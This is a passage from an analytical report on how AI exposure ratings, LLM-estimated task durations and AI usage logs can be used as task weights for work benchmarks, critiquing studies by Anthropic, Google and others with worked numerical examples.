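| Paralegals | 0.53 | 0.86 |
| Market research analysts | 0.50 | 0.89 |

Ratings fell most for physical work and live work with other people, and rose most for analysis and documents. The pattern is plausible, but Mouchel and colleagues had no independent human ratings to check the new labels against. The seven models are also fairly small and may underrate what larger ones can do.

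They did test how well the scores separate tasks with recorded Claude use from tasks without it. When one task of each kind is picked at random, the one with recorded use has the higher score 77% of the time in the 2023 ratings, counting ties as half, and 79% to 82% of the time in the four new versions. Part of that gain comes from the new scores being finer, since the 2023 ratings take only three values. Among tasks with a 2023 score of at least 0.5, the figure is 54% for the 2023 ratings, little better than the 50% expected by chance, and 64% to 67% for the new ones. In this group, the advantage remains when the new scores are rounded to the same three values.

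The comparison favors the old ratings because its usage measure, from Massenkoff and McCrory, counts a task as used only if its 2023 score was at least 0.5. Even if people use Claude heavily for a task that GPT-4 rated E0 in 2023, the measure counts it as unused, so the old ratings can never miss a used task. A second test avoids this by measuring how well the scores separate physical from non-physical tasks, as classified in a study of Microsoft's Copilot. All four new versions did better than the 2023 ratings at full precision, although the calibrated version with added evidence did worse after rounding.

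The added evidence didn't make the models better at ranking tasks on either test. It lowered the scores they gave and brought the averages for occupations closer to the pattern of Claude use. It would therefore add little for a benchmark designer who needs only a list of promising tasks, but it would greatly change an estimate of the number of exposed workers.

### Credit for software that doesn't exist yet

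The count of exposed workers also depends on the 0.5 in the formula for β, which is the credit a task gets if AI could speed it up only with extra software or image handling. Mouchel and colleagues varied this credit and recounted the US workers in occupations with exposure above 0.5.

| Credit for E2 and E3 | 2023 ratings | New index, uncalibrated | New index, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.5 million | 13.9 million | 8.6 million |
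| 0.25 | 10.5 million | 23.9 million | 16.8 million |
| 0.5 | 36.2 million | 39.0 million | 30.1 million |
| 0.75 | 61.5 million | 46.0 million | 38.0 million |
| 1 | 74.1 million | 48.7 million | 45.0 million |

Both new columns include the added evidence. The calibrated index has 6 million fewer exposed workers than the 2023 ratings at half credit but 3 million more at no credit, so only the half-credit comparison suggests that the earlier study exaggerated exposure. The 2023 ratings are more sensitive to the choice of credit because they put 41% of tasks in E2 or E3, compared with 12% to 24% for the new models given evidence. Most of the new models put more tasks in E1 than GPT-4 did.

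Counting an occupation as "exposed" only when its score passes 0.5 makes the results more sensitive to the credit given to E2 tasks. If 20% of a job's tasks are E1 and 70% are E2, its score is 0.2 plus 0.7 times the credit, so the occupation becomes exposed when the credit passes 0.43. In the 2023 ratings, raising the credit from 0.25 to 0.5 increases the average exposure of US workers by about 40%, from 0.25 to 0.35, but more than triples the number of workers above the cut-off. The average is therefore a safer main figure to report than the number of workers above a cut-off.

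Mouchel and colleagues conclude that no evidence could settle how much credit to give E2 tasks, because the answer depends on what the index is for. This seems too strong. Once somebody states a purpose, such as forecasting what a standard AI system will be able to speed up in three years, the credit becomes a prediction that can be tested. In 2023 the rubric's examples of E2 included summarising documents longer than 2,000 words and looking up current facts online, which ordinary chatbots now do. Of the tasks in that class, the calibrated index moves 18% up to E1, leaves 41% in the middle and drops 41% to E0. If these rather cautious raters are right, a credit of about 0.18 would have been more accurate than 0.5 for that forecast.

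A retraining programme that used the calibrated index instead of the 2023 ratings would also shift towards better-paid people. Under the 2023 ratings at half credit, 4.7% of workers in the lowest-paid fifth and 34% in the highest-paid fifth are in occupations above the line. Under the calibrated index, the shares are 0.5% and 38%. Platform selection accounts for some of the shift, since Claude's users do a lot of well-paid office work and the calibration favours models that give low scores to everything else.

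### Do the scores measure AI or desk work?

Rai (2026), in *Do AI Occupational-Exposure Scores Measure AI?*, argues that two leading scores largely measure how much thinking a job involves. Across 773 occupations, the index by Felten and colleagues and the GPT-4 ratings by Eloundou and colleagues have correlations of 0.85 and 0.70 with a simple index of cognitive ability, and −0.91 and −0.83 with manual ability. Occupations with higher scores tend to pay more, but for both scores the relationship turns negative once Rai controls for cognitive content. A study that finds a difference between exposed and unexposed occupations may therefore have found a long-standing difference between office work and manual work.

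Webb's patent index doesn't follow this pattern. Its correlation with cognitive content is 0.13, and its correlations with the other two scores are close to zero. This doesn't necessarily make it better, and Rai points out that nobody has shown what it measures.

A defender of the ratings could reply that language models work with text and ideas, so any good score should track cognitive work. This is a fair answer to the correlations, and Eloundou and colleagues' results lend it some support. In their data, exposure rises with the importance of writing and programming in an occupation and falls with the importance of science and critical thinking. All four are cognitive skills, so the ratings do more than separate cognitive work from manual work. They also count against any simple link between how hard a task is for people and how little AI could speed it up, since the GPT-4 ratings gave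 mathematicians an exposure of 100%.

But the defence doesn't justify the wage comparisons, which need the score to contain something about AI beyond cognitive content. The 54% result also counts against the defence. Most tasks that pass the 2023 threshold are presumably office work, and within that group the old ratings barely distinguish the tasks people bring to Claude from the rest. The newer ratings do this better, so the problem may lie more in GPT-4's labels than in the method. Rai's objection is strongest against economists who treat an exposure score as a measure of AI's effects, and weaker against someone who only wants to know which tasks are worth testing.

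### What a benchmark can take from a rating

A frequency-weighted score needs a weight and a success rate for every task, and a rating provides neither. Two tasks can both be rated E1 even if one takes up every morning and the other comes up once a year. Mouchel and colleagues take their time shares from O*NET's surveys of workers.

No one in these studies had an AI system do the tasks and then checked the results. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (2026) notes that β does not record workers completing tasks with AI. An E1 label does not include a failure rate, and the test for equal quality could allow some failures. For example, if a model enters a payment under the wrong account, the bookkeeper's client may not notice for months.

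Ratings are most useful for finding tasks where AI could apply, including work that doesn't yet appear in usage logs. They aren't a safe basis for deciding which tasks to leave out, because people evidently find AI worth using for some tasks even where raters see no way to halve the time. Of the 1,288 tasks with recorded Claude use in the calibration data, 24% fall in E0 under the calibrated index and 12% under the uncalibrated one. One example is critical care nurses documenting patients' medical histories.

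The halving test can also rank tasks in the wrong order by total time saved. If AI saves 20% of the time on a task that takes ten hours a week, the worker gains two hours, but the task is rated E0. A task that takes one hour a week is rated E1 if AI halves that time, which saves only 30 minutes.

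## Estimates of how much working time each task takes

Under the 2023 rubric with an updated prompt, 44% of the tasks listed for massage therapists count as exposed to AI, including writing treatment plans, keeping records and referring clients to other therapists. Hatgis-Kessell, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Time Spent on Work Tasks*, estimate that these exposed tasks take up only 16% of a massage therapist's working time.

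They surveyed ten earlier studies that add up tasks into jobs and found no agreed way to weight them. The main options are:

| Weight | How to get it | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Importance | Workers' average rating out of 5 | Time: a professor may spend hours on unimportant email |
| Core or supplemental | Core tasks count double | All differences within each group |
| Frequency | Occurrences per day or year | How long each occurrence takes |
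| Frequency × importance | Multiply the two ratings | Duration, except so far as importance reflects it |
| Time | Occurrences × duration | Nothing in principle, but the durations are missing |

O*NET's *Task Ratings* file doesn't include how long each task takes, so researchers who want to know each task's share of working time have to assume or estimate the durations.

### Treating every occurrence as equally long

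The simplest assumption is that all tasks in a job take the same time. In *Measuring the Intensive Margin of Work*, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) convert O*NET's seven frequency bands into yearly counts of 1, 4, 24, 104, 260, 780 and 2,080, and count workers who never do the task as zero. If half the workers in a job do a task daily and the other half never do it, the task's expected count is 130 a year. Dividing this count by the total for all the job's tasks gives the task's share.

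For farm labour contractors, this gives about 343 occurrences a year of paying wages and 116 of taking workers to the right site, or shares of 17% and 6%. If a round of payments took 15 minutes and a trip took an hour, the trips would take 116 hours a year and the payments 86, reversing the order.

Bouquet and Sheffi defend their approach by arguing that frequency varies far more than duration. Their counts range from 1 to 2,080, and they think it unlikely that one task takes more than ten times as long as another. When they assumed that non-routine tasks take twice as long as routine ones, the original shares still explained 86% of the variation in the new shares. When they assumed five times as long, the original shares explained 56%.

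This test gives every non-routine task the same extra length, so it can't detect the effect of differences among those tasks. The tenfold limit also looks too low. In the earlier bookkeeping example, checking an entry takes two minutes and closing the books takes 16 hours, a ratio of 480 to 1.

Mouchel and colleagues use these shares as the time weights in their exposure index, so the index may give too much weight to tasks that workers do often but quickly.

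Frequency-based shares also suggest that a benchmark can cover much of the work without covering every task. Bouquet and Sheffi estimate that a job's three largest tasks make up 31% of its work on average. Across the economy, they estimate that 425 tasks, or 5% of those studied, account for 45% of labour. Their sample covers jobs with about 65% of US labour input. Different task durations could change which tasks dominate and by how much.

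### Asking a model for the hours

Alex Tamkin and Peter McCrory used a more direct method in Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025). They gave Claude the full task list for an occupation and asked how many hours a week a typical worker spends on each task. They told Claude not to worry about the total because they would rescale the answers afterwards. Claude estimated, for example, that programmers spend 23% of their time writing and maintaining code and 15% analysing and rewriting programs.

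Tamkin and McCrory then multiplied each task's time share by the occupation's share of US wages to approximate the cost shares that Hulten's theorem requires. Combined with Claude's estimates of how much time AI saves, these weights implied that the AI systems of 2025 could add 1.8% a year to US labour productivity over a decade if everyone adopted them. Errors in the time shares directly affect this estimate.

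A direct estimate is meant to account for duration, unlike Bouquet and Sheffi's shares, but it is hard to check. Anthropic tested Claude on 1,000 software tasks with recorded completion times, and Claude's estimates had a rank correlation of 0.44 with the actual times. The developers' own estimates reached only 0.50, even though they knew the code and Claude saw only a title and description. Claude's result is respectable, but estimating how long one piece of software work takes is different from estimating how a programmer's week divides between coding, testing and meetings. Claude also tended to overestimate short tasks and underestimate long ones. If it does the same with weekly hours, its time shares will be too even.

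### Fitting durations to a seven-hour day

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also began by asking a model how long tasks take. When they multiplied its answers by O*NET's task frequencies, the total was more hours than people work. They settled on a method in which they ask the model only which of two tasks takes longer, then calculate the time estimates arithmetically.

The first step converts the frequency bands into occurrences per day. "Hourly or more" becomes seven, "several times daily" two and "daily" one. Rarer bands become fractions, adjusted where possible for the hours and weeks that people in the occupation work. The method then averages over all the workers surveyed, including those who never do the task. Even this step requires judgement, since Bouquet and Sheffi's yearly counts imply three occurrences a day for "several times daily", not two.

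In the second step, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 compares every pair of tasks within an occupation. The model is prompted to ignore how often workers do each task and consider a single occurrence, done without generative AI. For a long project such as writing a book, one occurrence means a day's meaningful progress. The method discards answers of "same" or "can't tell", and any answer the model gave a probability below 70%. It then ranks the tasks using the remaining comparisons.

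The third step is a linear program, a standard way to find the best numbers that satisfy a set of linear constraints. Write n(t) for how often task t occurs per day and d(t) for how many hours one occurrence takes. The constraints are:

Σ n(t) × d(t) = 7

d(a) ≥ d(b) + ε, for each task a ranked just above a task b

d(t) ≥ 0

The constraints are that the tasks together fill a seven-hour day, a task ranked as longer than another is longer by at least a small gap ε, and no task takes negative time. The day is seven hours instead of eight to leave room for breaks and unlisted work. Many sets of durations could satisfy these constraints, so the program picks the one with the largest difference between the longest and shortest task. A task's time share is n(t) × d(t) ÷ 7.

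Suppose a hypothetical barber does six haircuts, six clean-ups and four phone calls in a seven-hour day, with haircuts ranked longest and calls shortest, and ε is 15 minutes. To make haircuts as long as possible, the program assigns no time to calls and 15 minutes to each clean-up. The clean-ups take 1.5 hours, which leaves 5.5 hours for haircuts, or 55 minutes each. Haircuts therefore take up 79% of the day.

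That answer depends on the chosen gap and objective as well as the ranking. With a gap of six minutes instead of 15, the barber's haircuts would get 91% of the day. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also tried an objective that spreads time as evenly as the constraints allow. With the original 15-minute gap, it would give haircuts 56% of the day.

Real occupations have longer task lists, which leave less freedom. For 64% of occupations, no set of durations satisfied all the constraints, so the program dropped ranking constraints, starting with the shortest task, until a solution existed. Few solutions remain at that point, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues found that the choice of objective made little difference to their exposure results. Still, for the average occupation, the most different solution they found differed from the published one by the equivalent of moving about an hour a day from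 one task to another.

### What workers confirmed

To check the model's rankings, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues asked 10 or 11 workers in each of five occupations which tasks take longer. They compared the workers' combined ranking with the one from the linear program using Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders.

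| Occupation | Kendall's τ |
|---|---|
| Human resources managers | 0.66 |
| Secretaries and administrative assistants | 0.61 |
| Lawyers | 0.58 |
| Software developers | 0.57 |
| Customer service representatives | 0.50 |

A τ of 0.50 means that the rankings agree on 75% of pairs, and 0.66 means 83%. All the results except customer service were statistically significant. The typical worker's ranking had a τ between 0.46 and 0.67 with the combined ranking for their occupation, so the method's ranking matched the combined ranking about as well as a typical worker's did.

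The workers ranked tasks by how long each takes to do once. They didn't report how many hours a week they spend on each task, so the study supports only one input to the time shares. All five occupations are office jobs, so the estimates for massage therapists and other hands-on workers have not been checked in a similar way.

The published shares have a rank correlation of 0.55 with Tamkin and McCrory's estimates across 16,510 occupation-task pairs. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues chose the 70% cut-off partly because it gave the highest correlation with those estimates, so the agreement is not independent support. Both sets also rely on language models, so they may share errors.

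### Which jobs look exposed

Weighting by time lowers measured exposure for most occupations and raises it for the most exposed. For forest and conservation workers, exposure falls from 29% of tasks to about 4% of time, because keeping tallies of trees takes far less of the day than cutting them down or driving a bulldozer. For actuaries, it rises from 37% to 89%, because analysing statistics and calculating premiums fill most of their estimated day, while unexposed tasks such as negotiating terms and testifying before public agencies take up little of it.

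For actuaries, exposed tasks make up 37% of the list but 89% of the estimated working time. This means an exposed task would take, on average, roughly 14 times as much of the day as an unexposed one. Actuaries probably do spend most of their time on analysis, but no actuary has confirmed a difference that large.

Weighting tasks by time instead of by core or supplemental status replaces 11 of the 25 most exposed occupations. Nine of the 11 that drop out are clerical or customer-service jobs, including telemarketers, travel agents and insurance claims clerks. Their replacements are mostly analytical jobs, such as economists, statisticians and credit analysts. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues explain that updating a record or answering a customer is quick, while research, drafting and modelling take hours.

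That explanation fits only some of the jobs that left the top 25. Bookkeeping clerks dropped out even though the new weights raised their exposure from 76% to 80%. Brokerage clerks, desktop publishers and information security engineers also became more exposed but dropped out because the newcomers rose further. Judicial law clerks, for example, went from 39% to 91%. A policymaker who read only the list of departures could wrongly conclude that bookkeepers had become less exposed. The 25 least exposed occupations didn't change.

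### Occurrences and hours are different weights

Frequency is a poor guide to these time shares. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues ranked each occupation's tasks by frequency and by estimated time, and found a statistically significant correlation in only 131 of 876 occupations. The average correlation in those 131 was −0.32, so the more frequent tasks tended to take less total time. Importance correlated significantly with time in 504 occupations, with an average τ of 0.47 among them. Frequency multiplied by importance, counting only core tasks, correlated significantly in 575, with an average τ of 0.61. Whether a task was core explained only 1.3% of the variation in time.

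The weak result for frequency may come partly from the method. The program makes the shortest tasks as short as it can, as with the barber's phone calls, and short tasks are often frequent. Bouquet and Sheffi's conclusion that frequency dominates depends just as much on their assumption that durations differ by less than a factor of ten. Neither team measured durations, so the size of the gap between frequency and time is uncertain. But frequent tasks can clearly be short, so weighting by occurrences and weighting by hours are different proposals.

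Weighting tasks by hours instead of occurrences can greatly change a system's score. Suppose a bookkeeper makes 80 checks a month and closes the books once, and closing takes six times as many hours as all the checks together. An AI system that gets 99% of the checks right and succeeds at closing the books 40% of the time scores 98% when weighted by occurrences, but 48% when weighted by hours. The occurrence-weighted score is useful for deciding whether to trust the system's next result. The hour-weighted score is better for estimating how much of a bookkeeper's working time AI could take over, which is more relevant to predicting changes in jobs.

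A task's share of working hours can differ from its share of wages. In Bouquet and Sheffi's data, tasks that AI could speed up only with extra software make up 42% of labour but 51% of the wage bill, because better-paid workers do more of them. The wage figures divide each occupation's pay among its tasks in proportion to their shares of working time, so they can't show whether an employer would pay more for an hour of one task than for an hour of another in the same job.

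Like cost shares, all these weights go out of date as people adopt AI. METR (2026) points out that Tamkin and McCrory's estimate weights tasks by how people divided their time before AI. On that basis, people regularly use Claude for about 11% of wage-weighted tasks and save about 80% of the time on them. If workers did the same amount of each task as before, those tasks would shrink from 11% of the working day to about 2%. If people did much more of this work because it took less time, the share could fall less or even rise. A benchmark of how much existing work AI could take over should keep the old shares, but measuring what slows workers down now requires new ones.

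Better data would do more to settle these estimates than better modelling. Bouquet and Sheffi suggest calibrating durations with the American Time Use Survey, in which people record how they spend a day. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reply that the survey's categories are too broad to distinguish work tasks. Workers would have to record their time by O*NET task, and the five occupations in the ranking study would be a sensible place to start.

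## Logs of what people ask AI systems to do

Usage logs contain requests that people actually made, whereas exposure ratings and estimated hours are guesses about work. AI companies hold billions of these requests and publish statistics on samples of them. A benchmark designer could use those statistics as weights, but the logs consist of conversations, and other AI models do most of the steps needed to turn them into a count of tasks.

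### From conversations to counts

Iscenko, Strand and colleagues (2026), in *Google's AI & Economy ATLAS v1.0*, describe a typical process. They sampled 14.65 million interactions from two weeks in April 2026. These came from Google's Gemini app, from AI Mode in its search engine, and from the Gemini API, the interface through which developers build Gemini into their own software. After filters removed personal details, the process had five steps:

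1. A classifier labelled each interaction as work or non-work.
2. Gemini summarised each interaction.
3. A clustering program grouped similar summaries, and Gemini wrote a label for each group.
4. Gemini matched each work group to an occupation and one of its O*NET tasks, and each non-work group to a category from the American Time Use Survey.
5. The system deleted any group with fewer than ten users.

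Suppose a bookkeeper pastes in a bank statement and a ledger and asks which payments don't match. A summary of the request might read "compares two lists of payments", which fits an auditor's task as well as a bookkeeper's. The classifier has to infer the occupation from the request, so some of the weight that belongs to bookkeepers may go to auditors.

The task in a log can also be quite different from the user's job. For its June 2026 report, Anthropic linked a survey of about 9,700 Claude users to their sessions. Managers made up 23% of respondents, but management tasks made up only 4% of sessions, so managers evidently use Claude mostly for other tasks.

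The companies also count different things. Anthropic usually counts whole conversations, while OpenAI's study of ChatGPT counts messages. The June report found that a typical blog post takes 13 exchanges in Claude's chat products but one human prompt in Claude Code. Counting messages would give the chat version 13 times the weight of the Claude Code version, while counting sessions would weight them equally.

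### Where errors enter

Classifiers follow short written instructions. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) prints in full one prompt for judging whether a message seems likely to be related to employment. The prompt gives "rewrite this HR complaint" as an example of a work message and "does ice reduce pimples?" as an example of a non-work message. A school nurse could ask the second question at work, and the classifier would probably mislabel it as non-work.

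Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which three outside groups studied Claude logs. The groups wrote questions, Claude answered them for each conversation, and the researchers saw only the resulting categories and percentages. A poorly phrased question can lead Claude to put conversations in the wrong category, and the error may go unnoticed because no one can read the conversations. The groups tested their questions on WildChat, a public collection of AI conversations whose users tend to make casual and creative requests. Some questions that worked well there produced misleading categories on Claude's traffic.

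Anthropic compared its newest classifiers with a human researcher's ratings of a small set of conversations and calls the results "directionally accurate". Google used Gemini to write artificial conversations based on known categories, then measured how often its classifier recovered the right category. Artificial conversations are probably tidier than real ones. Iscenko and colleagues are more confident in their results for broad occupational groups than for single occupations, but a benchmark weighted by task needs fine-grained results. Surveys of workers also suggest that logs overstate how much AI is used for generic activities.

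Changing the model that classifies conversations can make users' behaviour appear to change. Anthropic calls a conversation "directive" if the user hands over a task with little back-and-forth. The directive share of conversations on Claude.ai, its chat product, rose from 27% in January 2025 to 39% in August, then fell to 32% in November. Between August and November, Anthropic also switched its classifier from Claude Sonnet 4 to Sonnet 4.5. It expects such switches to have modest effects and suggests that new product features encouraged more collaboration. That may be right, but running both classifiers on the same conversations would have shown how much of the fall was real.

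Estimates of the same share can differ by a few points within a single report. Anthropic's *Economic primitives* (January 2026) puts computing and mathematical tasks at 34% of Claude.ai use in one chapter and 36% in another. For the API, the two figures are 46% and 52%. Small differences between companies or months therefore deserve little weight.

Minimum counts protect privacy, but they also remove rare tasks. Anthropic drops any task with fewer than 15 conversations or fewer than five accounts. Google counts an O*NET task as one that people use Gemini for only if at least 25 users in its sample did so, and about 20% of tasks meet that threshold. A task that 24 users tried is therefore counted as zero, the same as a task nobody tried. A larger sample would raise coverage even if people's behavior stayed the same.

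The dates a log covers also affect how common a task appears. In Anthropic's data, tax questions were eight times as common on 14 April 2026, the day before the US filing deadline, as on an average day in May. Google's two-week sample includes that deadline, and Iscenko and colleagues warn that the deadline may have made tax-related occupations more prominent. A benchmark weighted by that sample could give tax work too much weight for the rest of the year.

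### Work and personal use

The main studies disagree widely about how much AI use is for work.

| Product | Period | Work | Other use |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, consumer plans | 2025 | 30% | 70% |
| Claude.ai | November 2025 | 46% | 35% personal, 19% coursework |
| Claude.ai | February 2026 | 46% | 42% personal, 12% coursework |
| Claude API | November 2025 | 74% | 26% |
| Gemini app and AI Mode | April 2026 | 14% | 86% |

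The ChatGPT figures come from the study by Chatterji and colleagues, as reported in the newsletter article *ChatGPT and Claude usage studies reveal shifting AI adoption patterns*. The study also sorts messages by what the user wants, classifying 49% as "asking" (for information or advice), 40% as "doing" (the user wants a task performed), and 11% as "expressing" (neither).

Some of the gap comes from differences between the products. AI Mode is part of a search engine, so people presumably bring it many of the questions they used to type into a search box. Many of Claude's users are programmers. The ChatGPT figures exclude business plans, and Google's taxonomy excludes paid API use and AI features in products such as its office software, so both probably understate how much people use AI for work.

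What people ask for also depends on who the users are. *How People Use ChatGPT: Conversation-Level Evidence from India, Nigeria, Brazil, and Pakistan* (2026) applied Anthropic's classifier for work, coursework and personal use to ChatGPT conversations from those four countries. Personal use was the largest category in each, and coursework was about as common as work. Because the study used Anthropic's own classifier, the contrast with Claude.ai must come mainly from differences in the product, countries and users.

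These differences are large enough to change which model scores higher on a benchmark. Suppose Model A succeeds at 90% of work requests and 75% of other requests, and Model B at 80% and 82%. If we weight these results by Claude.ai's shares of work and other requests, Model A leads 81.9% to 81.1%. With Google's shares, Model B leads 81.7% to 77.1%.

Restricting the comparison to one profession doesn't remove the problem. Three studies from late 2026 look at scientists:

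- Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) covers about 207,000 research sessions. Data analysis made up 33.7% of the sessions in Claude and 48.1% of those in Claude Code, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026).
- Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, studied more than half a million ChatGPT messages from 1,819 academic scientists. Reading and writing made up over half of the average scientist's scientific messages.
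- Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, found that scientists use Gemini for general analysis, coding and preparing manuscripts.

A benchmark of scientific work weighted by Claude Code sessions would mostly test data analysis, while one weighted by ChatGPT messages would mostly test reading and writing. Anthropic estimated that researchers spend 27.6% of their time on data analysis, so weighting by Claude Code sessions gives it nearly twice the weight that weighting by working time would. The scientists Anthropic surveyed rated generating ideas and gathering data as more important to their results than data analysis.

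### Chat and API traffic

What people ask AI systems to do can vary as much between products from the same company as between products from competitors. Anthropic's figures for November 2025 come from a million Claude.ai conversations and a million API records.

| | Claude.ai | API |
|---|---|---|
| Directive use | 32% | 64% |
| Computing and mathematical tasks | 36% | 52% |
| Office and administrative tasks | 8% | 15% |
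| Education tasks | 16% | 4% |
| Arts, design and media tasks | 11% | 6% |
| Average time a person would need alone | 3.1 hours | 1.7 hours |
| Success, as judged by Claude | 67% | 49% |

The API column is closer to what businesses automate. Companies use the API for tasks such as processing invoices, sorting email and drafting sales messages. API weights therefore seem more useful than chat weights for predicting which jobs will change.

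The two columns aren't fully comparable, because an API record is one prompt and one response, sometimes from the middle of a longer session. A judge that sees only that exchange could mark a job as unfinished when the next response completes it. This may explain some of the 18-point gap in success, though Anthropic also suggests that chat users succeed more often because they can correct the model as they go.

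### How far AI has spread through jobs

Iscenko and colleagues observed Gemini use in 68% of occupations, which account for 88% of US employment. In the median occupation with any use, people brought 21% of the listed tasks to Gemini. A task counts if 25 users anywhere in the world brought it to Gemini, so the 21% figure doesn't measure how many tasks a typical worker uses AI for. Axios' *Google: AI adoption at work is broad, but automation remains limited* (2026) misreports it as the average worker using AI for 21% of tasks.

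In Google's data, people used AI for at least a quarter of the tasks in about 30% of occupations. Anthropic's first report, from early 2025, gave 36%, and its January 2026 report gave 49%. The 49% combines all of Anthropic's samples so far, so a task that appeared once in 2025 still counts.

The companies' figures differ more on automation, and much of the gap comes from how they define it. Anthropic classed 45% of Claude.ai conversations and about three-quarters of API records as automation in November 2025. Google found that users tried to automate a task from end to end in less than 10% of its conversations about non-routine cognitive work, such as testing hypotheses or creative design. Anthropic would class "translate this paragraph into French" as automation, because the user delegates the request and takes the result. But a translator might make that request for one paragraph of a long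 contract and still do most of the job personally.

*Working with AI* (Tomlinson et al., 2025) sorts 200,000 conversations with Microsoft's Copilot chatbot by O*NET's intermediate work activities, classifying the user's goal separately from the AI's action. People most often wanted help with gathering information and writing, while the AI most often provided information, wrote, taught or advised. If someone asks how to fix a printer, the user's goal is to repair equipment, but the AI's action is to give instructions. A test weighted by users' goals would include the repair, which is what the user cares about, while one weighted by the AI's actions would include the explanation, which is what the chatbot has to get right.

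### How concentrated use is

Anthropic tracks the share of use that goes to the ten most common O*NET tasks.

| Sample | Claude.ai | API |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 21% | not reported |
| August 2025 | 23% | 28% |
| November 2025 | 24% | 32% |
| February 2026 | 19% | 33% |

The January 2026 report used the November sample, in which people used Claude.ai for more than 3,000 different tasks. One of them, modifying software to correct errors, accounted for 6% of Claude.ai conversations and 10% of API records. If a test were weighted by task frequency in the API data, this task would make up a tenth of the score.

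Anthropic's *Learning curves* (March 2026) reports the fall from 24% to 19% in chat and gives three reasons for it. Programmers were moving from chat to Claude Code, whose traffic appears in the API data. Coursework fell from 19% to 12% of conversations, partly because students in some countries were on winter break. New, more casual users also arrived, asking about sport, products and home repairs. Almost all the tasks had appeared in earlier samples, so the fall probably didn't come from people finding new uses for Claude.

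Claude Code also makes the API column harder to interpret, because it splits a programming job into many small calls that the classifier may label as different tasks. Coding's share of API traffic grew but spread across more categories, so the share of the ten most common tasks barely changed. The concentration of use depends partly on how software splits jobs into calls.

The June 2026 report has no comparable top-ten figure in its main text. Anthropic replaced its seven-day samples with continuous sampling and began classifying what each conversation produces. Explanations were the most common output of chat and Cowork, its agent for office work, at 17% of conversations, followed by documents and reports at 15% and guidance at 11%. In work conversations, documents and reports were most common, at 20%. These output categories are useful to benchmark designers because a task label such as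 "prepare financial reports" doesn't show whether the user wanted a finished report or an explanation of one.

Personal use in these products also rose from around 35% on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends, so the day of the week affects the weights. Anthropic had not updated the index again by mid-November 2026.

### Task length, skill, autonomy and success

The January 2026 report introduced five measures that Anthropic calls "primitives". Claude estimates each one from the conversation. The report compares a group of requests about software development with a group about managing everyday life.

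| Primitive | Example of a measure | Software development | Everyday life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task complexity | Time a person would need without AI | 3.3 hours | 1.8 hours |
| Skill | Schooling needed to understand the prompt | about 14 years | about 9 years |
| Use case | Share of requests that are for work | 64% | 17% |
| Autonomy | Claude's freedom to make decisions, from 1 to 5 | about 3.5 | about 3.5 |
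| Success | Share of requests Claude completes | 61% | 78% |

Without these measures, a benchmark designer can get only the weight of each task from a log. The success measure adds an estimate of performance, but Claude makes that estimate by judging its own work, often without information about what happened after the conversation.

On Claude.ai, success falls only slightly as requests become more advanced, from 70% for tasks that need less than a high-school education to 66% for college-level ones. Length matters more in the API data, where success drops from about 60% for tasks that would take a person under an hour to about 45% for those that would take five hours or more. The API trend line reaches 50% at 3.5 hours. The Claude.ai line would reach 50% at about 19 hours, but that figure is an extrapolation.

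Users choose which tasks to bring to Claude and may ask for advanced help only when they expect it to work, so these results may understate how much Claude's success rate falls on work that is harder for people. METR avoids this problem by giving every model the same tasks. Anthropic points out that a better model might not raise the success rate in its logs, because users could start bringing harder versions of the same tasks.

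Anthropic also combines success with working time in a measure called effective AI coverage:

effective coverage = Σ time share × success rate

Effective coverage is the weighted score from the start of the report, with weights based on the time workers spend on each task and success rates from a log. Only two of the nine tasks listed for data entry keyers appear in Claude's logs, but one of them is reading and entering data, which takes up most of their time and has a high success rate. Their effective coverage is therefore among the highest of any occupation. Claude covers half of microbiologists' tasks, but not the laboratory work that takes the most time, so their effective coverage is lower than the share of tasks covered.

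Radiologists also score higher on this measure than on a simple count, because Claude succeeds in conversations matched to the tasks of interpreting images and writing reports. Combining the two kinds of data can be misleading here, because a patient's question about what an uploaded scan shows could be matched to the image-interpretation task. Claude's success in answering it would be poor evidence that it can do a radiologist's work.

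### Adjusting productivity for success

Anthropic's earlier estimate, that AI could add 1.8% a year to US labour productivity for a decade, assumed that every use saved the estimated time. The January 2026 report multiplies each task's saving by its success rate:

productivity gain ≈ Σ wage share × success rate × log(time without AI ÷ time with AI)

Counting failures lowers the estimate from 1.8 percentage points a year to 1.2 with Claude.ai data and to 1.0 with API data. The tasks and their weights stay the same, so weighting by frequency alone would miss this drop.

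The adjustment may still overstate the time AI saves. Suppose a task takes an hour by hand and ten minutes with AI, and the AI succeeds 67% of the time. Anthropic's formula counts this as a reduction to about 18 minutes. But if the worker spends ten minutes on each attempt and does the task by hand when the AI fails, the average is 10 + 0.33 × 60, or about 30 minutes. Anthropic defends its method for tasks with several parts, where workers use AI only on the parts it does well, but this requires workers to know in advance which parts those are.

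The success-adjusted estimate fell further, to 0.8 points with Claude.ai data and 0.6 with API data, when Anthropic accounted for bottlenecks by assuming that workers can't easily replace one task with more of another.

The minimum number of conversations a task needs to be included affects the estimate even more than the success adjustment does. The 1.8 figure includes only tasks with at least 200 conversations in a sample of a million. If Anthropic had included every task with at least 15, the estimate would have been about 5 points a year. Anthropic says it chose 200 because that cut-off reproduced the earlier result, which came from a smaller sample, so the new 1.8 does not independently confirm the old one. Some cut-off is reasonable, because a task that appears 15 times in a million conversations is hardly in regular use across the economy. Anyone building a benchmark from the same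 log would also have to decide which rare tasks to exclude.

### What is missing from a log

Usage logs leave out people who don't use AI. Iscenko and colleagues found that home health aides, fast-food workers, cashiers and retail salespeople were among the occupations that used Gemini least relative to their numbers. The median salary in their data, weighted by conversations, was around $83,000, roughly $20,000 above the US median. Yin and Ogut have studied this bias, called platform selection, which arises because a product's users are not a random sample of workers. Reweighting occupations to match employment would help, but it would still treat the cashiers who use Gemini as typical of those who don't.

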